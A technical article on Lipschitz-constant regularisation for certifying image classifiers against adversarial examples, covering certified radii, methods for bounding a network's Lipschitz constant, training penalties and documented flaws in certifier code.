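# Lipschitz-constant regularisation as a defence against adversarial examples

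## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and certified radii

Lipschitz-constant regularisation methods train neural networks so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Researchers use these methods mainly to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a classifier err. If an upper bound on the constant is known, a short calculation gives, for each prediction, a distance within which no perturbation can change it. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values.

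### Origin of the idea

Attacks on classifiers predate the current generation of deep networks. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and small neural networks that recognised handwritten digits. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) credits the first attack on deep image classifiers to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples".

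Given an image x and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network assign the wrong label to x + r while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Finding the shortest r exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of r and the network's loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weight until the label changed. This worked for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label pictures of various objects as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

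Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network still classified about half the images correctly when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, whereas adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations also caused errors in a network they were not built against. The researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and built perturbations against one of the two. Enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, these caused 43% error in the other network, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

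To explain the fragility, Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then sets negative values to zero, the bound is the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The eight weight layers of AlexNet had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is roughly 790,000, so the bounds allow a tiny change in the pixels to cause an enormous change in the output. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough one rules them out. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, in the hope of better generalisation, but reported no experiment with the penalty.

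The same paper does contain an early measurement of how much accuracy can fall as resistance increases. With a plain linear classifier on MNIST, stronger weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) raised the average distortion needed to fool the classifier on every training image from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

### Lipschitz constant, logits and margin

A classifier with C classes computes C scores for each input x. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. Write F(x) for the vector of logits. The Lipschitz constant L of the network is the smallest number for which

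‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. For a linear map the constant is the spectral norm of its matrix: a matrix that triples lengths along one axis and halves them along the other has L = 3. For a differentiable function with a single output, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the constant is the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere on a convex domain. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity over a neighbourhood of one input only, and it can be much smaller than L.

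The definition applies to the logits rather than the predicted class because the class jumps at a decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a bounded constant, that a function with such jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Computing L exactly is hard for all but small networks, so practitioners use an upper bound instead. Everything below stays valid with an upper bound, though the guarantees become weaker.

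A small constant alone protects nothing. Divide all the logits of a network by 1,000 and L falls by the same factor, yet every prediction, and every adversarial example, stays as it was. What matters is L in relation to the lead that the correct class has over its rivals. This lead is the margin,

M(x) = F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x),

where y is the correct class. The margin is positive when the network classifies x correctly and negative when another class scores higher.

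A large margin is equally uninformative without a known constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, for an ordinary 56-layer network and for a network with L at most one. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network has a margin of only about 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The formula derived next implies that the ordinary network's constant is at least about 100.

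### The certified radius

A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that a correct prediction with margin M has a certified radius of

M / (√2 L)

under Euclidean distance. The proof needs only the definition of L and some school algebra.

Let δ be a perturbation of x. By the definition of L, the vector of logits moves by at most L‖δ‖. Now pick any rival class j, and let a be the change in the correct logit and b the change in the logit of class j. These are two entries of the vector that moved, so their squares cannot add up to more than the squared length of the whole movement:

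a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The lead of class y over class j changes by a − b, and the worst case is that the correct logit falls while the rival rises. In that case the loss is |a| + |b|. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, 2|a||b| is at most a² + b², and therefore

(|a| + |b|)² = a² + b² + 2|a||b| ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2L²‖δ‖².

Taking square roots shows that the lead shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The lead over every rival was at least M before the perturbation, so it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than M / (√2 L).

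The factor √2 arises because L‖δ‖ bounds the Euclidean length of the change in the whole logit vector, so the two logits share one bound. If only the correct logit changes, it can fall by at most L‖δ‖, and the gap closes by the same amount. If both logits change equally in opposite directions, each can move by L‖δ‖/√2, and the gap closes by √2 L‖δ‖, which is the maximum. Bounding each logit's change separately by L‖δ‖ would give the smaller radius M / (2L). Luo and colleagues derive the same factor geometrically, by writing the gap as the dot product of the logit vector with a vector of length √2 whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. They also show that the factor becomes 2^(1 − 1/p) when the p-norm measures both the input and the logits. This equals √2 for Euclidean distance (p = 2), and 2 when distance means the largest change in any single coordinate (p = ∞), because both logits can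 then change by the full amount at once.

A prediction with a margin of 1.4 from a network with L = 4 has a certified radius of 1.4 / (1.414 × 4), or about 0.247. This is larger than a perturbation budget epsilon (the largest perturbation that an attack or a certificate considers) of 36/255, or about 0.141, so the certificate covers the prediction at that budget. A perturbation of this length could change one colour value of an 8-bit image by 36 of its 255 steps, or many values by less. The certificate does not cover the prediction at epsilon = 0.5, which would require a margin of about 2.83 with L = 4. Halving L to 2 while keeping the margin would raise the radius to 0.495, still just below 0.5. The lack of a certificate at 0.5 is not evidence that an adversarial example exists at that distance.

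The gap between the certified radius and the true distance to the nearest adversarial example varies greatly. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured it in a network trained without controlling the Lipschitz constant. The median radius they could certify was 0.012, while the median perturbation with which an attack fooled the network was 0.97, about eighty times larger. Most of the gap came from a loose upper bound on L. They also give a finer certificate for networks whose last layer is linear. The difference between logits y and j then depends on the difference between two rows of that layer's weight matrix, w_y − w_j, so one can replace √2 L by ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers and take the smallest radius over all rival classes j. This never gives a smaller radius than the basic formula if L is the product of the last layer's constant and that of the preceding layers.

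Such certificates are appealing because they take little computation. Once the bound on L is available, the margin comes out of the same forward pass that produces the prediction. Exact verification decides whether any adversarial example exists for a given network, input and perturbation budget. As Brau and colleagues recall, this problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which rules out exact verification for large networks.

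### Clean, certified and empirical accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at a budget epsilon is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted label no perturbation of size up to epsilon can change. Nobody can compute true robust accuracy for a network of useful size, so researchers report two substitutes.

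Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least epsilon. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy because all of these inputs are robust, but other robust inputs may lack a certificate because the bound on L is loose. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a specified attack has searched for a perturbation within epsilon. It is an upper limit because any input misclassified under the attack is not robust, but a better attack may cause further misclassifications.

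Suppose a network labels 820 of 1,000 test images correctly, certificates cover 580 of them at some epsilon, and 670 withstand an attack at the same epsilon. Then between 58% and 67% of the images are robust, because the 90 that withstand the attack but have no certificate may or may not be robust. The comparison makes sense only if both figures use the same epsilon, distance measure and images.

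The upper limit is suspect because it depends on the effort and knowledge behind the attack, whereas a certificate holds whatever the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the architecture, parameters and gradients, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Many defences that looked strong have failed against better attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many of the defences just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference gave inadequate protection.

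A certificate holds only if the program that issues it is sound. The theorem behind it assumes exact real arithmetic, but a deployed certifier works with rounded numbers. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at epsilon = 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance were too common for this figure to be correct.

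A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. At deployment the correct class is unknown, so the program computes the radius from the gap between the two highest logits. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, the formula certifies the same wrong prediction throughout the neighbourhood. A network that gives every image the same logits has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation can change its prediction. This is why certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, which would give such a network a score of 10% on ten equally frequent classes at any epsilon.

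### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a training step with two parts. The first searches within the budget around each training input for the perturbation that raises the loss most. It uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss and moves the result back inside the budget if it has left. The second part is an ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs. The method doesn't require knowing L, and it has given the highest empirical robustness so far. Brau and colleagues put the best result on CIFAR-10 at 74% robust accuracy. But the search finds only an approximate maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the trained network has no robustness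 guarantee. A Lipschitz method limits the network's response to all perturbations, including those that no attack has yet found.

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees and can start from any classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines a smoothed classifier that returns the class the original classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. More noise can increase the radius but reduce accuracy. The probabilities have no closed form, so one must estimate them by running the original classifier on many noisy copies of each input. The resulting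 guarantee holds only with high probability, whereas a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one pass.

The two approaches are more closely related than this suggests. A lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) states that, after the transformation Φ⁻¹, each smoothed class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original network. Brau and colleagues use this lemma to connect the fields. The gap between two such transformed scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius above. The factor is 2, not √2, because the lemma bounds each score separately rather than the whole vector.

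### Three ways to control the constant

Because the certified radius is M / (√2 L), training has to keep L small, or at least known, and make the margins large relative to L. Brau and colleagues distinguish methods for controlling L by where the constraint acts.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each weight matrix W, where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are orthogonal and of length one, which makes the layer's Lipschitz constant one. Training balances the penalty, weighted by β, against classification errors, so the weights come close to this target without necessarily reaching it. One can still certify such a network by bounding its Lipschitz constant L after training, but the penalty does not set a limit on that bound in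 advance.

Some layers enforce a Lipschitz bound through their architecture. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by Φ(θ), where Φ now denotes a fixed map whose output has no singular value above one. The simplest such map divides a matrix by its spectral norm. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz for any θ, and so is any chain of such layers with 1-Lipschitz activations between them. Training has to evaluate Φ in every forward pass and differentiate through it in every backward pass, but many designs can compute Φ(θ) once after training and store it.

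The optimiser can also enforce the constraint. Training starts from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length exactly. An ordinary gradient step would make them non-orthogonal, so the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points off the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices, then moves along that surface, using for instance a matrix exponential. Apart from rounding errors, each weight matrix keeps a Lipschitz constant of one throughout training, and the network needs no special map to make its weights orthogonal.

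## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

Certificates use an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L instead of its exact value. A loose bound shrinks the certified radius, and a value below the true constant can make the certificate false.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each hidden neuron is either on or off for a given input. For all inputs that share the same on-off pattern, a ReLU network multiplies the input by one fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices for the patterns it can reach. A hidden layer of 100 neurons allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, though many may never occur.

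Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number ℓ, even when the network has a single hidden layer and is defined by two weight matrices. They showed that an efficient method for deciding this could also be used to minimise a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide the question for all networks in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and a simple grid search works well for inputs with up to about five dimensions.

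The spectral norm of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of all logits with respect to all pixels) at sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on L, because the norm may be larger at an input outside the sample. Training also requires a value of L and its gradient with respect to the weights at every step, so computing the bound must take little more computation than the forward pass.

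### The product bound

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has L_g. Applying the definition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖,

so the constant of the composition is at most L_g L_f. A network is a long composition of this kind. Biases cancel in the difference between two outputs, and ReLU has a constant of one because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| never exceeds |a − b|. For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, this leaves

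L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Other activations contribute their own constants. Luo and colleagues point out that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, whereas Scaman and Virmaux had listed it as 1, which makes the bound four times larger than necessary for every sigmoid layer.

The bound grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a margin of 1.4 has a certified radius of 1.4 / (1.414 × 1,024), or about 0.001. This radius is too small to cover any altered 8-bit image, because the smallest possible change, one step in one colour value, has length 1/255, or about 0.004.

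The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' spectral norms. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second, each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. With ReLU between them, the two layers only replace negative coordinates with zero, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most, after passing through the activation, aligns with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much misalignment can reduce the constant in an idealised case, where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the directions are random. Each activation layer then reduces the constant by a factor of about π, so with five weight matrices the product is about 100 times too large. They describe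 this as the best improvement one can hope for from accounting for misalignment, since the directions in trained networks are not independent.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects About Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap between the largest sampled Jacobian norm and the product bound in networks trained without controlling the Lipschitz constant. For a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs, the largest norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the whole input square, while the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, the product bound exceeded the largest sampled norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. The sampled norm can't be used in a certificate, but it is probably much closer to the true constant on realistic images. When they mixed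 the 1,000 images with the highest norms in the smaller ResNet18 to look for steeper points, the norms rose by less than a factor of two. Penalising the product bound during training makes it much tighter, so these gaps are a poor guide to networks trained that way.

### Power iteration

The product bound needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix W. The usual method is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector v of length one.
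2. Multiply v by W, then multiply the result by the transpose Wᵀ.
3. Divide the new vector by its length, which keeps the numbers from overflowing or vanishing.
4. Repeat the multiplication and division for a chosen number of rounds, then take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate.

The method works because multiplying by WᵀW scales the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part with the largest singular value grows fastest and eventually dominates. A convolutional layer is also a linear map, but its matrix is usually too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out by differentiating ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer, because the gradient is WᵀWv. Training code often carries v over from one step to the next, so one round per step may be enough.

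The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because it is the factor by which W stretches one vector, and the spectral norm is the maximum of that factor over all vectors. Stopping early therefore gives a value that is too small. If the starting vector has no component along the top singular direction, the method may never converge to that direction.

Small errors in the estimated spectral norms compound across layers. If ten layers each have a true norm of 2 and power iteration stops at 1.982 for each, less than 1% too low, the estimated product is 935 instead of 1,024, and every certified radius is 9% too large. These radii may still be valid, since the product of the true norms may exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant by much more than 9%, but the calculation no longer proves that they are.

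### Gram iteration

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from M₀ = W and repeatedly replaces the matrix with its Gram matrix, M_{i+1} = M_iᵀM_i, which squares all the singular values. After n rounds, one computes the Frobenius norm of M_n, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and takes the 2ⁿ-th root.

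The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest of them, and the result is an upper bound after any number of rounds. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, which tightens the bound quickly. The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 2 and 1. Power iteration starts from a vector whose component along the direction with singular value 2 is a tenth of its component along the other direction.

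| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 2.000 |

Gram iteration is slowest when all singular values are equal. For a 128 × 128 orthogonal matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, 11 rounds reduce the bound from the Frobenius norm of 11.3 to about 1.001. Each round multiplies two matrices, whereas power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector. The extra computation matters little when certifying a finished network, because the bound needs computing only once.

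### Semidefinite bounds

Even when the spectral norms are exact, their product is a loose bound because it ignores how consecutive layers interact. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the whole network at once. It uses the fact that an activation function acts on each neuron separately and has a slope within known limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU.

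Consider one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by d. Let u_i be the resulting difference in the value entering hidden neuron i, and w_i the difference in the value leaving it. Because the slope lies between 0 and 1, w_i lies between 0 and u_i, and so w_i(u_i − w_i) ≥ 0. Now give each neuron a weight λ_i ≥ 0 and look for the smallest ρ such that

ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂w‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i w_i (u_i − w_i)

for all vectors d and w, with u = W₁d. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so the change in the output, ‖W₂w‖, is at most √ρ ‖d‖. Hence √ρ is an upper bound on L. The inequality holds for all d and w exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and the entries of that matrix depend linearly on ρ and the weights λ_i. Finding the smallest ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global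 minimum.

In the example of the two layers that undo each other, LipSDP with a separate λ for each neuron gives the true constant, 1. A version with one λ for the whole layer needs less computation but gives 2.125, and the product bound gives 4.

The computation required rises steeply with the size of the network, because the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the large program into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows linearly with depth. They compared several methods on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs. The results below are for a network with 60 layers of 100 neurons. The bounds in the last three rows hold only within distance 1 of a chosen input.

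| Method | Bound on L | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4.9 × 10¹² | not reported |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 94,285 | 194 |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 5,743 | 962 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed-form version | 2,219,502 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, fast version | 13,917 | 277 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, accurate version | 6,496 | 1,109 |

LipSDP had to split the network into blocks of ten layers, multiply the blocks' bounds and run on three processors to finish within an hour. Its tightest bound is still about 850 million times smaller than the product bound. But 16 minutes for one bound is far too slow for training, which needs a new bound after every weight update. Training methods therefore use the product bound or a refinement of it that is quick to compute, such as LipLT.

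### Local bounds

A certificate for one image requires only a bound on how the network behaves near that image. If L_r bounds the local Lipschitz constant within distance r of the input, the certified radius is the smaller of r and M / (√2 L_r). The radius cannot exceed r because the bound L_r does not cover points farther away.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local computes, layer by layer, an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant within distance r of a chosen input. For each neuron, it takes the incoming value at that input and bounds how far the value can move within the region. The resulting interval narrows the range of possible slopes of the activation function. A ReLU neuron whose interval is entirely negative has slope 0 throughout the region, and one whose interval is entirely positive has slope 1. The method uses these narrower ranges in the semidefinite program for each layer.

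The local bound becomes tighter as r shrinks. For a random network with 5 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was 67.0, while the local bound was 12.2 for r = 5 and 1.6 for r = 0.2. At r = 0.0016 the local bound fell to 0.235, the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest value a valid bound can take. However, a local bound must be computed separately for each input, whereas a single global bound applies to all inputs.

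Xu and Sivaranjani report that their method gave a mean certified radius of 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.00199 obtained from the product bound of 236.4. They tested it on 20 images and a single MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The network used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and was trained with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. For each image, they computed local bounds at eight values of r from 1/2 down to 1/256 and kept the largest certified radius.

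Locality accounted for the smaller part of this gain. At r = 1/2 the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, so it hardly depended on the individual image, yet it was already 3.9 times smaller than the product bound. Shrinking the region reduced it further by a factor of only about 1.6. The certified radii were also small compared with the distances at which attacks usually failed. When projected gradient descent was run within distance 0.5 of each test image, about 40 times the mean certified radius, the network misclassified only 4.25% of the images. Stronger attacks might cause more errors, but on average the certificates cover only a small fraction of that distance.

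### False certificates in the GloRo code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined the reference code for GloRo ("globally robust") networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021 with a training loss that encourages certifiable predictions. The coding errors mentioned earlier were three exploitable flaws in this code.

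The most damaging error was in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing the vector by it. This is harmless when the length is near one. But for a layer whose only weight is 10⁻⁵, multiplying a unit vector by WᵀW gives a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added constant. The division then leaves the vector much shorter than length one, and the code returned a spectral norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, below the true 10⁻⁵.

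Tobler and colleagues used this to attack the certifier. They trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The network computed essentially the same function as before, because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. The code nevertheless reported tiny Lipschitz constants, which led to the false robust accuracy of 98.42% at epsilon = 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Since the test set has 10,000 images, true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. More rounds of power iteration would not have helped, because the fault was in the normalisation.

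The code also mishandled ties. When computing the strongest rival, it excluded every class whose logit equalled the highest one, rather than only the predicted class. If all logits were equal, no rival remained and the code certified the prediction at any epsilon, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent towards an output of all zeros. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

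The remaining flaw came from the limited precision and range of floating-point numbers. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower end of the 32-bit range, the code rounded the Lipschitz bounds to zero and so certified every output at every distance.

To rule out such errors, the researchers wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test predictions at epsilon = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. Several attacks failed to change 97.46% of the predictions, so the certifier was within 1.72 percentage points of the best possible result. Computing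 the bounds was slow, taking 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but each prediction then took only about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even the verified certifier relies on the assumption that the network computes its logits exactly. Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this assumption can fail. A network running in floating point has no finite Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

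For normally trained networks, the effect is negligible in practice. Murray found false certificates for all three earlier models, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among 8-bit images at the usual values of epsilon found none.

An adversary who controls the weights can do far more. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and set the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the sums in the output layer pick up large rounding errors that the cancelling biases do not remove. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at epsilon = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within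 that distance that the network classified differently. The same manipulation produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. These counts are lower limits because the search could have missed some false certificates.

Murray's certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the logits anywhere within epsilon of the input. The separate bound is needed because rounding error doesn't shrink with the distance between inputs, so a larger Lipschitz constant can't account for it. The margin must then exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus the rounding bound. The certifier also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit floating point while tracking the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. The stricter test reduced certified robust accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring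 the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss.

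## Penalties computed from the weights

A straightforward way to keep the Lipschitz constant small is to add a term to the training loss that grows with it. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ R(W₁, …, W_K),

where R is a function of the K weight matrices and λ ≥ 0 is a number that the researcher chooses before training. If R depends on the weights alone, computing it takes the same time for any number of training images.

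λ sets how much an increase in R adds to the total. If R is the product bound and λ = 0.01, a change in the weights that raises the bound by 1 lowers the total only if it also lowers the average classification loss by more than 0.01. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Doubling all the logits of a correctly classified image raises this probability and so lowers the loss, but it does not make the network more robust. When λ = 0, the optimiser can keep lowering the loss in this way. A positive λ penalises larger logits, which favours weights that widen the margins relative to the bound. If λ is too large, the weights shrink until every image gets nearly the same logits, and accuracy collapses.

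### The spectral-norm penalty

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato proposed penalising the spectral norm of each weight matrix, mainly to improve accuracy on new data. One common form of the penalty is R = ½(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²). Its gradient with respect to a matrix W is σuvᵀ, where σ = ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, v is the unit vector that W stretches most, and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv. Power iteration can be used to estimate σ, u and v.

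A gradient step on the spectral-norm penalty shrinks only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same fraction. For example, if a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 0.5, halving its spectral norm by weight decay leaves 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, while halving it with the spectral-norm penalty leaves 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The product bound is the same in both cases, but the second matrix preserves more of the differences between inputs. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, give this as a reason to prefer spectral norms to weight decay.

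They also prefer the product of the norms to the sum, because the certificate depends on the product. Scaling one layer's weights down and the next layer's up by the same factor leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, so a sum penalty tends to equalise the norms. Once they are equal, reducing the sum also reduces the product, by a much larger percentage. With ten layers of norm 2, lowering every norm to 1.8 cuts the sum by 10% and the product by 65%.

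Gouk and colleagues objected in 2021 that the product can be large enough to make training difficult. Kuang and colleagues reply that floating-point numbers have ample range to represent it, and that optimisers which adapt their steps to the size of the gradient can handle the large gradients at the start of training.

### Parseval networks

The penalty in Parseval networks, (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², equals (β/2) Σ (s² − 1)², where the sum is over all the singular values s of the weight matrix W. It therefore grows when a singular value falls below one as well as when it rises above one. Small singular values do not raise the Lipschitz bound, but they shrink some of the differences between inputs, which reduces the margins.

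The gradient of the penalty is 2βW(WᵀW − I). A gradient step with step size η therefore replaces W with

W − 2ηβ W(WᵀW − I).

This leaves the singular vectors as they are and maps each singular value s to s − 2ηβ s(s² − 1). If the step size satisfies ηβ = 1/4, the new value is

s(3 − s²)/2.

Starting from s = 0.5, successive steps give 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Progress speeds up near one because each step turns a small distance e from one into about 1.5e². A value between 1 and √3 drops below one in a single step, as when 1.5 becomes 0.563, and then rises towards it. But a value of 3 becomes −9, which means a singular value of 9 with one singular vector reversed, and the next step gives 351. This step size is therefore safe only if the weights start out small enough.

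These steps use only the gradient of the penalty. In training, the classification loss also has a gradient, and the weights settle where the two cancel. Suppose the classification loss falls by 0.5 for each unit by which a layer's largest singular value s rises. With β = 1, the gradients cancel where 2s(s² − 1) = 0.5, which gives s ≈ 1.107. Ten such layers have a product bound of about 2.8. Raising β to 10 reduces s to about 1.012 and the product to about 1.13, but it makes classification errors count for less relative to the penalty. No finite β brings s to exactly one as long as the classification loss still falls as s rises.

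The target WᵀW = I is also impossible when W has more columns than rows. A layer that maps 784 pixels to 100 neurons has a 100 × 784 matrix, whose 784 columns cannot all be orthonormal in a space of 100 dimensions. At least 684 eigenvalues of WᵀW are zero, so the penalty never falls below 342β. For such a layer, the penalty can use ‖WWᵀ − I‖² instead, which is zero when the rows are orthonormal.

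### Penalising the product bound

Kuang and colleagues add the product bound to the training objective, minimising the classification loss plus λ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖W_K‖. In an ordinary network, the bound can exceed the steepest slope found by many orders of magnitude, which they attribute to dead neurons, biases and ill-conditioned weight matrices. They argue that it becomes tight once training penalises it.

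A dead neuron gives the same output for every input that reaches it. If one layer computes y = max(0, 1000x) and the next computes max(0, −1000y), the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is one million, but the true constant is 0 because the output is always zero.

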